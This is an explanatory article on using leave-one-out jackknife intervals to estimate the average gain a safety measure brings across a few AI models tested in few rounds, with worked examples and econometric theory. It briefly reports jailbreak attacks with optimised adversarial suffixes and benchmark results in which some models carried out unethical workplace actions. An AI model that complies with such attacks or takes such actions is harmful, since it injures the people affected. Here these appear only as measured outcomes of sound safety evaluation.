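# Jackknife intervals for the average safety gain of different AI models tested in few rounds

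## Averaging safety gains over models and what the jackknife computes

An average safety gain is the mean improvement that a safety measure brings to a group of AI models. The measure may be a filter, extra training or an edit to a model's weights. Evaluators score each model with and without it, then average the differences over the models. Because they test a limited number of models a limited number of times, a similar study would give a somewhat different average, and a confidence interval expresses how different it might be. The leave-one-out jackknife is one way to build that interval, by dropping each model in turn, recomputing the average from the rest, and checking how much it changes.

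Averages over models are common in the safety literature. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, strengthened the components that detect harmful requests and trigger refusals in six language models. They then attacked the models with harmful requests, each followed by a string of text that a search program had optimised to make models comply. On average, the share of requests that drew a safe response rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, a gain of 26.5 percentage points. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports that the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 points under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Margins of error are much rarer. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only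 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

### The table of models and rounds

Let N be the number of models and T the number of rounds, where a round is one complete pass of the evaluation over all the models. In the simplest design the evaluator runs every model twice in every round, once with the safety measure and once without. The safety score could be, for instance, the percentage of attack attempts that the model withstands. The results fill a table with a row for each model and a column for each round, and every cell holds a pair of scores. Two models from an invented study with three rounds might look like this:

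| Model | Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Without the measure | 60 | 52 | 61 | |
| A | With the measure | 70 | 50 | 65 | |
| A | Difference | 10 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | Without the measure | 71 | 58 | 70 | |
| B | With the measure | 74 | 73 | 79 | |
| B | Difference | 3 | 15 | 9 | 9 |

A model's estimated gain is its average difference over the rounds, which is 4 points for model A and 9 for model B. Both models scored lower in round 2, perhaps because that round used a harder set of attacks. A shift that all models in a round share is called a round effect. It lowers both scores in a cell by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference.

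This is a paired experiment in which each model is compared with itself. The pairing also removes the large, irrelevant differences between models that are safe to begin with and models that are not. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) illustrates the effect with an experiment on eight pairs of classrooms, in which one classroom in each pair watched an educational television programme. Ignoring the pairs gave a standard error of 7.8, almost twice that of the paired analysis.

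Pairing cannot remove variation in the gains themselves. Gains are heterogeneous when the true gain differs from model to model, and published results suggest that this is the normal case. *SafeRI* (2026) reports one safety method on four vision-language models, with gains in the average safety score of 2.32, 0.71, 1.16 and 0.78 points. *SEDATE* (2026) reports far larger differences. Its intervention on neurons that several languages share cut the rate of unsafe outputs by more than 50 points on several base models, which had no safety training. On instruction-tuned models, the cut was 40.12 points for a Mistral model in English, but at most 14.60 for a Llama model in Japanese. Some of this variation is noise from the finite number of test runs, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a spread from 15 to 50 points.

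### Standard error, interval and coverage

The eight-model example below has a mean gain of 6 points, but a second study would not give exactly 6 again. The standard error is the standard deviation of the mean across hypothetical repeats of the study. The evaluator has only one table of results, so they have to estimate the standard error from that table. A 95% confidence interval then runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it, where 1.96 is the multiplier for a normal distribution.

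Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. For a 95% interval, it should be 95%. An interval with 85% coverage misses the true value in 15% of studies, three times the intended rate. An interval with 100% coverage never misses, but it is wider than necessary and can include zero even when there is a real gain. Arawjo, whose software package uses simulation to choose interval methods for small AI evaluations, aims for coverage slightly above the nominal level, preferring to err on the side of caution.

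The definition doesn't specify what stays the same from one repetition to the next, and coverage depends on this. A repeated study could use the same models with new rounds, or new models and new rounds, and the true value is different in the two cases.

### Leaving out one model at a time

Maurice Quenouille introduced the leave-one-out idea in 1949 to reduce the bias of an estimate. John Tukey named the method the jackknife and, according to *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (Efron and Gong, 1983), used it in 1958 to estimate standard errors.

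Write ĝᵢ for the estimated gain of model i and m for the plain average of the N estimated gains. Let m₋ᵢ be the average of the remaining N − 1 models once model i is gone. The jackknife estimate of the variance of m is

V = ((N − 1)/N) × Σ (m₋ᵢ − m̃)²

where m̃ is the mean of the N leave-one-out averages and the sum runs over all models. The standard error is the square root of V.

For a plain average this reduces to something familiar. The N gains add up to Nm, so removing model i leaves a total of Nm − ĝᵢ spread over N − 1 models:

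m₋ᵢ = (Nm − ĝᵢ)/(N − 1)

Subtracting m from both sides gives

m₋ᵢ − m = (m − ĝᵢ)/(N − 1)

Dropping a model therefore moves the average away from that model's gain, by its distance from the average divided by N − 1. Those distances sum to zero over the models, so the leave-one-out averages have mean m, and m̃ is simply m. Putting this into the formula for V:

V = ((N − 1)/N) × Σ (ĝᵢ − m)²/(N − 1)² = Σ (ĝᵢ − m)²/(N(N − 1)) = s²/N

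Here s² is the ordinary sample variance of the estimated gains, Σ (ĝᵢ − m)²/(N − 1). The jackknife standard error of a plain average is therefore the usual standard error of a mean, s/√N, with models as the observations. The definition includes the factor (N − 1)/N because any two leave-one-out averages share all but two of the N models and so lie very close together, and the formula has to scale their small spread up to the right size. Cowles (2017) explains in *The Jackknife* that the factor was chosen to make the result exactly right for a mean.

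The worked example has eight models, of which A and B are the two in the table above.

| Model | Estimated gain | Distance from the average | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | 6.29 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 5.57 |
| C | −2 | −8 | 7.14 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 5.14 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 6.00 |
| F | 1 | −5 | 6.71 |
| G | 15 | 9 | 4.71 |
| H | 3 | −3 | 6.43 |

The gains add up to 48, so the average is 6. Their squared distances from it add up to 228, which makes s² equal to 228/7, or 32.57. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 4.07 and a standard error of 2.02. The long way round leads to the same place: the squared distances of the eight leave-one-out averages from 6 add up to 4.65, and seven eighths of that is 4.07. The normal 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.02, or 2.0 to 10.0 points. (Whether 1.96 is a large enough multiplier for as few as eight models is a matter of dispute.)

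The jackknife variance of the average is just s²/N, which can be computed without deleting any models. Efron and Gong introduce the average as a problem for which the jackknife is unnecessary. One use of the deletions is to show how much each model affects the average. The last column shows that model G matters most, since the average falls from 6 to 4.71 without it. Similarly, the four gains in *SafeRI* average 1.24 points, but only 0.88 without the first model, Qwen3.5-9B.

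The jackknife's other use is that it also applies to designs where it does not reduce to s²/N. The identity with s²/N relies on every other model's estimated gain staying the same when one model is dropped. This fails if, for example, the evaluator applies the measure to a model in some rounds and withholds it in others, instead of running both versions in every round. Round effects then no longer cancel within a cell, and the evaluator has to estimate them from all the models together. Removing one model changes the estimated round effects, and therefore the estimated gains of all the remaining models.

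Lu and Su (2025), in *Two-Way Mean Group Estimators for Heterogeneous Panel Models with Fixed T*, work out the jackknife for this harder case. They use panel data, the economists' term for a table of units observed over several periods. The units correspond to models and the periods to rounds. They fit all the unit effects jointly with the period effects, average the unit effects, and then repeat the entire fit with each unit left out in turn. The variance formula has the same form as V above. They caution that the usual shortcut, which takes the spread of the individual estimates around their average, is hard to justify in their setting, because with few periods no single unit's estimate converges to its true value. In the with-and-without design, the shortcut and the jackknife are the same calculation, except that the divisor may be N or N − 1.

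### What the jackknife variance estimates

So far this is algebra, true of any eight numbers. Whether V is a good estimate of the uncertainty depends on where the numbers came from. Split each estimated gain into the model's true gain gᵢ and a noise term eᵢ:

ĝᵢ = gᵢ + eᵢ

The noise averages zero over repeated rounds and has variance vᵢ, which may differ between models. We assume the noise is independent across models. For now, we treat the true gains as fixed and write ḡ for their mean.

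The sum of squared distances in V equals Σ ĝᵢ² − Nm². The expected value of its first part is Σ gᵢ² + Σ vᵢ, because the expected square of a noisy number is its true value squared plus the noise variance. The average m has true value ḡ and, with independent noise, variance Σ vᵢ/N², so the expected value of Nm² is Nḡ² + Σ vᵢ/N. Subtracting the second from the first:

E[Σ (ĝᵢ − m)²] = Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)² + ((N − 1)/N) × Σ vᵢ

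Division by N(N − 1) then gives the expected value of the jackknife variance:

E[V] = Σ vᵢ/N² + Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²/(N(N − 1))

The first term is noise, the variance that m would have if the evaluator repeated the study on the same N models. The second term comes from differences in gain between models, and it disappears only if the measure helps every model equally.

The number of rounds T enters the formula for E[V] only through the noise variances vᵢ. If a model's differences have variance σᵢ² in a single round and the rounds are independent, then vᵢ = σᵢ²/T. If the rounds are correlated, vᵢ is different, but the formula for E[V] still holds. The evaluator does not need to know vᵢ to compute V, since the noise is already part of the spread between the estimated gains, and can compute V even from a single round. Leaving out rounds instead of models would estimate a different quantity.

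The differences of model A in the first table (10, −2 and 4) have a sample variance of 36, as do those of model B, so an average over three rounds has a noise variance of about 12. If this holds for all eight models, the noise term is 8 × 12/64 = 1.5, which leaves about 2.57 of the total of 4.07 for differences between the true gains. Doubling the number of rounds to six would halve the noise term and lower the standard error from 2.02 to about 1.82. An unlimited number of rounds would lower it only to 1.60, because the models' true gains would still differ.

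That second term belongs there if the eight models are independent draws from a larger population and the target is the average gain in that population. A different draw of eight models would have had a different mean true gain, and the interval should allow for that. Hsiao and Pesaran (2004), in *Random Coefficient Panel Data Models*, prove this by treating each unit's coefficient as a random draw. They show that the expected sum of squares contains one part from the draws and one from the estimation noise, and that the two parts add up to the true variance of the average. The estimate is unbiased even with few periods if the errors are independent and the explanatory variables are strictly exogenous, i.e. unrelated to the errors in every period.

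If the target is the average gain of these eight models only, the second term does not belong in the variance. The models' true gains would be the same in any repetition, so only noise can change the estimated average. In the example, the correct variance would be 1.5, the standard error 1.22 and the interval 3.6 to 8.4, compared with 2.0 to 10.0 from the jackknife. With enough rounds, the correct interval would shrink to almost zero width, while the jackknife interval would stay more than six points wide.

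Research on paired experiments reached the same conclusion. In that setting, the randomness comes from a coin toss that decides which member of each fixed pair receives the treatment. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, gives the standard variance estimator for this design, s²/N, computed from the paired differences. On average it is too large unless the effect is the same in every pair. Fogarty (2016), in *Regression assisted inference for the average treatment effect in paired experiments*, identifies the excess as the spread of the true effects, in large samples and for closely related estimators. In his simulations, the 95% intervals covered the truth about 95% of the time when effects were constant and in all 1,000 repetitions when effects varied between pairs.

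For a fixed list of models, then, the jackknife is conservative. That may be tolerable for an evaluator who wants to avoid overstating a gain, but less so for one trying to detect a small gain. The analyst of a paired experiment has little choice but to accept this, because each pair yields only one difference, which is not enough to separate noise from real differences in effect. An evaluator with two or more rounds can do better, because the spread of a model's scores across rounds provides information about vᵢ.

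### Where opinions divide

Everyone accepts the algebra but people disagree about when it applies, starting with whether the models are a sample or a fixed list. Chu and colleagues present their six models as evidence about language models in general, which suggests a sample, although they did not draw the six at random from any larger set. A company that wants to know whether a filter improves the eight models it sells has a fixed list.

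Even if the sampling view is accepted, there may be too few models. The formula for E[V] is exact for any N of at least two, but it gives the average of V over many studies, and the V from one study of eight models can be well below or far above that average. Lu and Su justify their interval with a theorem in which the number of units grows without limit. Arawjo's package does not report statistics for fewer than 15 observations. Those observations are mostly test items, but a table of eight models would fall below a similar minimum for models.

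The models may also not be independent, and adding more models does not necessarily fix this. Three of the four models in *SafeRI* belong to the Qwen family, and Chu and colleagues' six include two Llama models and two Qwen models. If related models respond similarly to a safety measure, four of them carry less information than four unrelated models would. The jackknife still counts each as an independent observation, so its interval for the population average is then too narrow and overstates how precisely that average is known.

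## The view that few rounds are enough when there are many models

An evaluator learns little about any single model from three rounds. In the eight-model example, the noise in one model's estimated gain has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, while the average gain is only 6 points. Those who trust the jackknife with so few rounds accept this, but they argue that the interval is for the average over models, and noise in the individual gains can cancel out across many models just as it can across many rounds.

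The argument starts from the formula for E[V]. Suppose the N models are independent draws from a population in which gains have mean μ and variance τ², and write v̄ for the average of the noise variances vᵢ. The formula then simplifies to

E[V] = (τ² + v̄)/N

Hsiao and Pesaran proved that this is also the true variance of the average m around μ. Using fewer rounds raises v̄, which makes m less certain. It also spreads the estimated gains more widely, which raises V, on average by exactly as much as the true variance of m rises.

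If the earlier example had 100 models instead of eight, with the same noise variance of 36 per round and τ² of about 20.6, the standard error would be 0.75 points with one round, 0.57 with three and 0.49 with twelve. No number of rounds could bring it below 0.45. The one-round interval would be about two thirds wider than the narrowest possible, but it should contain μ just as often.

The interval requires a large N for two reasons. First, the multiplier 1.96 is right only if the average is close to normally distributed, which is true of an average of many independent estimates even if the individual estimates are not normal. Second, the V from a single study has to be close to its expected value. For roughly normal estimates, the standard deviation of V is √(2/(N − 1)) times its expected value, or 14% of it for 100 models. Neither requirement depends on T. Econometricians call this fixed-T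 theory, in which the number of units grows while the number of periods stays small.

### Allowing for round effects

The simple argument assumes that the noise in one model's estimated gain is independent of the noise in another's. That fails in the harder design, where the evaluator applies the measure in some rounds and withholds it in others, because an error in the estimated round effects then affects every model. Lu and Su extend the argument to this case. In the notation used here, their equation for a single safety measure is

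yᵢₜ = gᵢxᵢₜ + aᵢ + rₜ + λᵢfₜ + uᵢₜ

| Term | Meaning in a safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| yᵢₜ | Safety score of model i in round t |
| xᵢₜ | Treatment: 1 if model i has the measure in round t, 0 if not |
| gᵢ | True gain of model i |
| aᵢ | Usual score of model i without the measure |
| rₜ | Round effect |
| λᵢfₜ | A shock fₜ, such as a new type of attack, times the sensitivity λᵢ of model i to it |
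| uᵢₜ | Remaining noise |

The treatment could also be a quantity, such as the strength of a filter, and there could be several treatments at once. Model i's gain gᵢ is the population mean μ plus a deviation dᵢ, and μ is the quantity to be estimated.

With only a few rounds, nobody can estimate the shocks and sensitivities separately, so Lu and Su split each shock into its average impact, which becomes part of the round effect, and each model's departure from that average, which becomes part of the noise. If a new attack lowers the average model's score by 8 points and one model's score by 12, the round effect includes 8 points and the other 4 count as noise for that model. This is harmless as long as a model's extra sensitivity is unrelated to the rounds in which it has the measure. Lu and Su cite a study that tested a similar condition on fourteen data sets and rejected it in only one.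 This is weak reassurance for AI models, because an evaluator might well switch a filter on first for the models that a new attack affects most.

A mean group estimator estimates each model's gain separately and then averages the results. The standard version, which Pesaran and Smith introduced in 1995, estimates a model's gain from its own scores alone and ignores round effects. If the measure is on mainly in rounds with hard attacks, their difficulty lowers the estimated gain. Lu and Su's two-way mean group estimator avoids this with the joint least-squares fit described earlier. In their main simulations, where the true average was 1, the standard version was off by between 0.27 and 0.76, depending on the design. The two-way version was never off by more than 0.025 on average.

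### What Lu and Su prove

By their Theorem 3.1, as N grows and T stays fixed, the estimate m approaches μ, and √N(m − μ) approaches a normal distribution. Its variance, Ω, is the variance of the true gains plus a noise term that includes the error from estimating the round effects.

Ω can depend on chance, because with only three rounds the shocks in those rounds don't average out, however many models there are. An evaluator whose three rounds had small shocks would then have a different Ω from one whose rounds had large shocks. Lu and Su therefore use stable convergence, a stronger form of convergence than usual, which in effect treats the shocks as fixed.

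Lu and Su prove in Theorem 3.2 that N × V, where V is the jackknife variance, approaches Ω whatever the shocks turned out to be. So (m − μ)/√V approaches a standard normal distribution, and the coverage of the 95% interval approaches 95%.

The proofs need these conditions, restated here for a single on/off measure:

- Given the treatments and the shocks, the noise terms and sensitivities of different models are independent and average zero. This includes strict exogeneity of the treatments.
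- The true gains of different models are independent draws with the same mean, μ. Their variance may be zero.
- A model's noise is uncorrelated with its gain.
- Every model has the measure in some rounds and not in others, and there are at least three rounds.
- The noise term in Ω settles down to a positive value as N grows.
- Extreme values are rare enough for moments a little above the sixth to exist. Scores that run from 0 to 100 satisfy this easily.

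These assumptions allow the round effects to follow any pattern, including a steady trend towards harder attacks. They also allow one model's noise to be correlated from round to round, and some models to be noisier than others. Gains can be related to treatments, so the evaluator can apply the measure more often to the models that benefit most. In an AI evaluation, the assumptions most at risk are probably independence between models, which is undermined when models come from the same family, and strict exogeneity, which fails if evaluators look at one round's scores before choosing the next round's treatments.

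### Why the whole fit has to be repeated

A small invented example shows what refitting adds. An evaluator introduces a filter in stages, to 100 models over three rounds:

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 models) | Off | On | On |
| B (50 models) | Off | Off | On |

Group B doesn't have the filter in rounds 1 and 2, so the least-squares fit uses it to estimate how the difficulty changed between those rounds. Group A has the filter in rounds 2 and 3, so the fit uses it to estimate the change between those two.

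Suppose one model in group A scores 10 points too high in round 2 by luck. Its estimated gain is the average of its scores in rounds 2 and 3 minus its score in round 1, adjusted for round effects. The luck raises the estimated gain by 5 points, which on its own would raise the average over 100 models by 0.05 points.

The luck also distorts the round effects. Group A's average score now drops by 0.2 points too much from round 2 to round 3, which makes round 3 look 0.2 points harder than it was. The fit compensates by adding 0.2 points to the estimated gain of every model in group B and 0.1 points to that of every model in group A. This raises the average by another 0.15, so the round effects account for three quarters of the total effect of 0.20.

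The plain spread of the estimates, s²/N, leaves out most of this because it depends on how far each estimated gain lies from the average, and those distances barely change when all the gains shift by nearly the same amount. But if the evaluator drops the lucky model and repeats the fit, the luck disappears from the round effects too, which removes the full 0.20.

The difference can be large. If each score has a noise variance of 18, which matches the earlier 36 for a difference between two scores, and τ² stays at 20.6, the plain spread gives a variance of about (20.6 + 1.5 × 18)/100, or a standard error of 0.69. The correct variance is (20.6 + 6 × 18)/100, or a standard error of 1.13. A nominal 95% interval based on the plain spread would contain the true average only about 77% of the time.

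Lu and Su prove the general version of this. For large N, the distance of each leave-one-out average from the mean of all of them is approximately

m₋ᵢ − m̃ ≈ −(dᵢ + wᵢ)/(N − 1)

Here dᵢ is the model's deviation from the mean gain, and wᵢ is the total noise the model contributes through its own gain and through the round effects. For a model in group A, wᵢ is 2uᵢ₂ − uᵢ₁ − uᵢ₃, which has a variance of 6 × 18.

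Lu and Su had to prove it because the usual theory of the jackknife assumes a fixed number of parameters, whereas here each additional model adds its own gain and baseline. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) gives an example of a jackknife that fails for this kind of reason when estimating the average of the squared group means from a few observations per group. The simple estimate is too high, and with two observations per group, the jackknife correction makes it too low by the same amount. The example shows why Lu and Su couldn't rely on the textbook result, but it doesn't count against their interval, because that jackknife corrects the bias of an average of squares rather than building an interval for a mean.

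Lu and Su object to the plain spread because no single model's estimated gain converges. That cannot fully explain why the plain spread fails, because no single model's estimated gain converges in the with-and-without design either, and s²/N works there. The staged example suggests that the problem is the error that the models share.

Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels*, use the plain spread after estimating period effects. They study very short panels in which some units' treatments hardly vary, and they shrink the unreliable estimates for those units. The error of the resulting average falls more slowly than 1/√N, while the error in the period effects falls like 1/√N and eventually becomes negligible by comparison. With the threshold they recommend, the ratio of the second error to the first falls like N^(−1/6). Leaving aside an unknown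 constant, that ratio is 0.46 for 100 units and 0.22 for 10,000. This is little help to a study of 100 models, and it doesn't apply to the staged example, where every model's treatment varies substantially and both errors fall at the same rate.

Another option is the bootstrap, which draws whole models at random with replacement and repeats the fit on each new sample. Lu and Su found that it performed about as well as the jackknife in simulations, but they considered its validity much harder to prove.

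### Coverage in simulated studies

The theorems describe what happens as N grows without limit, so they don't show how many models are enough. Lu and Su checked this with simulated data from four designs, all with round effects and shocks that affect units differently. In design 1, every unit has the same gain. In design 2, the gains vary but are unrelated to the treatment. In design 3, a unit's gain influences how much its treatment varies. Design 4 has two treatments, both related to the gains, and noise that carries over from one round to the next. For each combination of design, N and T, they generated 250 data sets and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true value.

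| N | T | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 (4 in design 4) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 3 (4 in design 4) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 3 (4 in design 4) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
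| 100 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Coverage ranges from 0.94 to 0.98. With 250 repetitions, a true coverage of 0.95 has a simulation error of √(0.95 × 0.05/250), or about 0.014, so we would expect results between roughly 0.92 and 0.98 even if true coverage were exactly 0.95. The simulation is too small to distinguish a coverage of 0.95 from 0.93 in any single cell.

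The best direct evidence for the view that few rounds are enough comes from comparing the rows of the table. Coverage averages 0.96 over the twelve cells with the fewest rounds, at the top of the table, and 0.95 over the twelve cells with ten rounds. If few rounds damaged the interval, coverage should be lowest in the top rows.

Lu and Su also tried a ridge version of the estimator, which pulls a unit's estimated gain towards zero if that unit's treatment varies little. They recommend it for small T because its overall error is smaller. Its coverage was between 0.92 and 0.97, with an average just under 0.95. In two further designs without the uneven shocks, coverage was 0.92 to 0.97 for the main estimator and 0.91 to 0.97 for the ridge version.

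The evidence has two important limits. First, no simulated study had fewer than 50 units. Of the safety studies described earlier, the MLCommons benchmark comes closest with 39 text models, while Chu and colleagues tested six models and *SafeRI* tested four. Second, the simulated data were generated to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the units' gains and noise are independent and the treatments don't depend on the noise. The table therefore supports the claim that 50 independent units are enough for the large-sample approximation, but it doesn't show how the interval performs when the models are related.

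### When the gains are related to the treatment

The main rival to the mean group estimator is the pooled estimator, which fits one common gain to all models at once. It is often more precise, especially when the gains are all equal. Pesaran and Yang show that, without round effects, the pooled estimate p is also an average of the individual estimated gains, but a weighted one:

p = Σ Sᵢĝᵢ / Σ Sᵢ, with Sᵢ = Σₜ (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ)²

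where x̄ᵢ is the model's average treatment over the rounds. The weight Sᵢ measures how much the treatment of model i varies. For an on/off measure that is on in k of T rounds, it equals k(T − k)/T, which is largest when the measure is on half the time.

The unequal weights do no harm if they are unrelated to the gains. If they are related, which econometricians call correlated heterogeneity, the pooled estimate approaches the wrong value as the number of models grows:

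μ + Cov(Sᵢ, gᵢ)/E(Sᵢ)

Suppose an evaluator has six rounds and cares most about poorly protected models. Half of the models are poorly protected, gain 12 points from the filter and are tested with it in three rounds. The other half are well protected, gain 4 points and are tested with it in one round. The average gain is 8, but the pooled estimator gives the two groups weights of 1.5 and 0.83, so its estimate is 9.1. Adding more models of both kinds narrows the interval around 9.1 without moving it toward 8. Pesaran and Yang show that adding more rounds doesn't remove this kind of bias either.

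The mean group estimator avoids the problem because it gives every model the same weight, as the average gain does. Under strict exogeneity, each estimated gain is the true gain plus noise with mean zero, whatever the treatment pattern, so the plain average is unbiased. In a complete with-and-without design, the pooled estimator also weights all models equally, so the two estimators agree. If some models miss rounds, for instance because a provider withdraws a model halfway through the study, the pooled estimator gives those models less weight and the two can differ.

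Two of Lu and Su's main designs have correlated heterogeneity. In those designs, the pooled estimator was off by 0.49 to 0.54 when the true value was 1. The error was about the same for 50 units as for 200, and for three periods as for ten.

Pesaran and Yang found the same problem in independent simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 units and no period effects. With a moderate degree of correlated heterogeneity, the pooled estimator was off by about 0.35 when the true value was 1. A test that should reject the true value in 5% of data sets rejected it in 54.5% with 1,000 units and two periods, and in every data set with 5,000 units and three periods. The corresponding 95% intervals therefore covered the true value in 45.5% of data sets in the smaller study and in none in the larger one.

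For the mean group estimator, the same test rejected the true value in 3.7% to 6.1% of data sets whenever there were at least three periods, which means a coverage of 94% to 96%. This also supports the view that a few rounds can be enough, but only for far more units than any evaluator is likely to have.

### Testing whether pooling is safe

An evaluator who wants the extra precision of pooling can test whether the two estimators agree. Lu and Su build on a 1978 idea by the econometrician Jerry Hausman. If gains are unrelated to treatments, both estimators approach μ, and the difference between them should be small compared with its standard error. If the difference is large, the pooled estimator is probably biased.

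Both estimates come from the same data, so the evaluator can't find the variance of their difference by adding the two variances. Hausman's original formula subtracts one variance from the other, but it requires one of the estimators to be the most precise available, and Pesaran and Yang point out that neither of these is. Lu and Su use the jackknife again. They leave out each model in turn, recompute both estimates and record the difference Δ₋ᵢ = m₋ᵢ − p₋ᵢ. With Δ̃ as the mean of these N differences, the test statistic for a single measure is

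J = (m − p)² / V_Δ, where V_Δ = ((N − 1)/N) × Σ (Δ₋ᵢ − Δ̃)²

A value above 3.84 rejects pooling at the 5% level. Pooling can pass this test even when gains differ widely between models, as in design 2, as long as the gains are unrelated to the treatments.

Lu and Su applied the test to two economic data sets. For health spending in 167 countries over 18 years, the mean group estimate of the effect of income was 0.94 and the pooled estimate was 0.72. The test rejected pooling for income alone (p = 0.027) and for income and a second variable jointly (p = 0.009). For the output of 508 manufacturing companies over eight years, the two methods gave similar estimates of the effect of labour (0.67 and 0.65), and the joint test didn't reject pooling (p = 0.84).

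In the simulations, the test wrongly rejected pooling in 2% to 8% of data sets, which is compatible with the intended 5%. In design 3 with three periods, it detected the pooled estimator's bias in 87% of data sets with 200 units, 68% with 100 and 44% with 50. So with 50 models and three rounds, the test would miss a bias of half the true gain more often than it would detect it, and passing the test is not a good enough reason to pool.

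## The view that few or unequal models need wider intervals

Fixed-T theory describes what happens as the number of models grows, but safety studies often have between 5 and 30. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of models in several comparable benchmarks: 10 in XSafety, 15 in AgentHarm, 16 in Agent-SafetyBench, 18 in LinguaSafe and 30 in Lumen-bench itself. Lu and Su's simulations began at 50 units. Statisticians who study small samples accept the jackknife for estimating the variance but consider the multiplier of 1.96 too small for so few models. They also warn that intervals become less reliable when a few models dominate the estimate.

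### Why 1.96 is too small

The multiplier 1.96 would be right if √V were the true standard error of a normally distributed average. With eight models, √V is only a rough estimate of that error. Even if the estimated gains are independent and normal with equal variances, V is less than half its expected value in about one study in six. The interval is then less than 71% as wide as it should be. Studies in which V is too high don't make up for this, because extra width adds less coverage than missing width takes away.

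Under the same conditions, (m − μ)/√V exactly follows Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom for any N of at least two. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval with a multiplier of 1.96 contains the true average, and which multiplier would give 95% coverage.

| Models (N) | Coverage with 1.96 | Correct multiplier | Width compared with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 12.71 | 6.5 times |
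| 3 | 81% | 4.30 | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 88% | 2.78 | 1.4 times |
| 8 | 91% | 2.36 | 1.2 times |
| 15 | 93% | 2.14 | 1.1 times |
| 30 | 94% | 2.05 | 1.04 times |

In the eight-model example, the t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom gives an interval of 1.2 to 10.8 points, compared with 2.0 to 10.0 from the normal distribution. The difference matters more in smaller studies. The four gains in *SafeRI* have a mean of 1.24 and a standard error of 0.37, so the normal interval runs from 0.51 to 1.97 and the t interval from 0.06 to 2.43.

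For 50 models, the normal interval covers the true average 94.4% of the time, which is too close to 95% for Lu and Su's simulations to show a difference. The two views therefore agree about large studies but disagree about using the large-sample interval in small ones.

### Models with unequal noise

The t distribution is exact only if all the estimated gains have the same variance, which is unlikely. A model that withstands half of all attack attempts has noisier scores than one that withstands nearly all of them, and evaluators may run an expensive model fewer times.

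Bakirov and Székely found in *Student's t-test for Gaussian scale mixtures* (2005) that unequal variances cannot raise the error rate of the ordinary two-sided t-test above its nominal level when the estimates are independent and normal with a common mean and the level is 5% or lower. A 95% t interval therefore contains the true value at least 95% of the time, no matter which models are noisy.

An extreme case helps explain this. Suppose seven of eight estimated gains equal μ exactly and the eighth is off by x. The average is then off by x/8. The squared distances from the average add up to 7x²/8, and dividing by 8 × 7 gives V = x²/64, so the standard error √V is also x/8 in size. The average is therefore always one standard error from μ, and the interval always contains μ, because the error that moves the average also widens the interval. In a milder case, where four models have equal noise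 and the other four have none, the t interval covers μ 98.4% of the time.

The guarantee does not hold at every confidence level. A 60% interval for eight models has a multiplier of 0.90, so in the extreme case it would never contain μ.

Ibragimov and Müller, in *t-statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, built a general method on this result. The analyst divides the data into at least two groups, estimates the quantity of interest in each, and applies the t-test to the group estimates. If each group is one model, this gives the t interval above. A model's results may be correlated across rounds in any way, but the estimates for different models must be independent and approximately normal. The method therefore doesn't apply to the staged design, where all the models share the errors in the round effects.

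Some evaluators have to compare two separate groups of models because they cannot test every model both with and without the measure. For instance, the measure may be a kind of training that only some developers use. According to *Inference with few treated units* (2025), Ibragimov and Müller later gave conditions under which an adjusted t-test is conservative for comparing two groups with unequal variances. The review cites an application to an experiment with 11 treated and 7 untreated units.

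### Skewed gains

Fixed-T theory needs only the average to be close to normally distributed, whereas the t interval for a few models needs each estimated gain to be. The noise in these estimates may well be close to normal if every score is based on hundreds of attack attempts. But the true gains may not be, because a model that already resists most attacks has almost nothing to gain from a safety measure, while a few vulnerable models can gain a lot.

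Lumen-bench has this pattern. Bonás and colleagues gave 30 models simulated workplace tools and asked them to do clearly unethical things, such as excluding job applicants with disabilities. They ran 108 scenarios in five languages, without social pressure and with five kinds of it. Each version ran once under a neutral system prompt and once under a prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests. The second prompt is in effect a safety measure, so the study tests each model with and without the measure in a single round. On average, harmful actions fell from 13.64% to 2.76% of trials, a gain of 10.9 points.

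Few models were near this average. Across both prompts, the average rate of harmful action was 8.2%, but the median was only 1.4%, and five of the 30 models accounted for 70% of the total. Fourteen models had a rate below 0.9%. Since each prompt makes up half of a model's trials, none of them can have gained more than 1.8 points.

A small sample from a population like this can be badly misleading. Suppose a measure brings a gain of 50 points for one model in ten and nothing for the rest, so that the true average gain is 5 points. Then 43% of studies with eight models include none of the models that benefit, compared with only 4% of studies with 30 models. When a study includes none of them, all its estimated gains are close to zero. If there is also little noise, the interval is a narrow band around zero that misses the true average, and a larger multiplier would hardly help because the band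 is so narrow.

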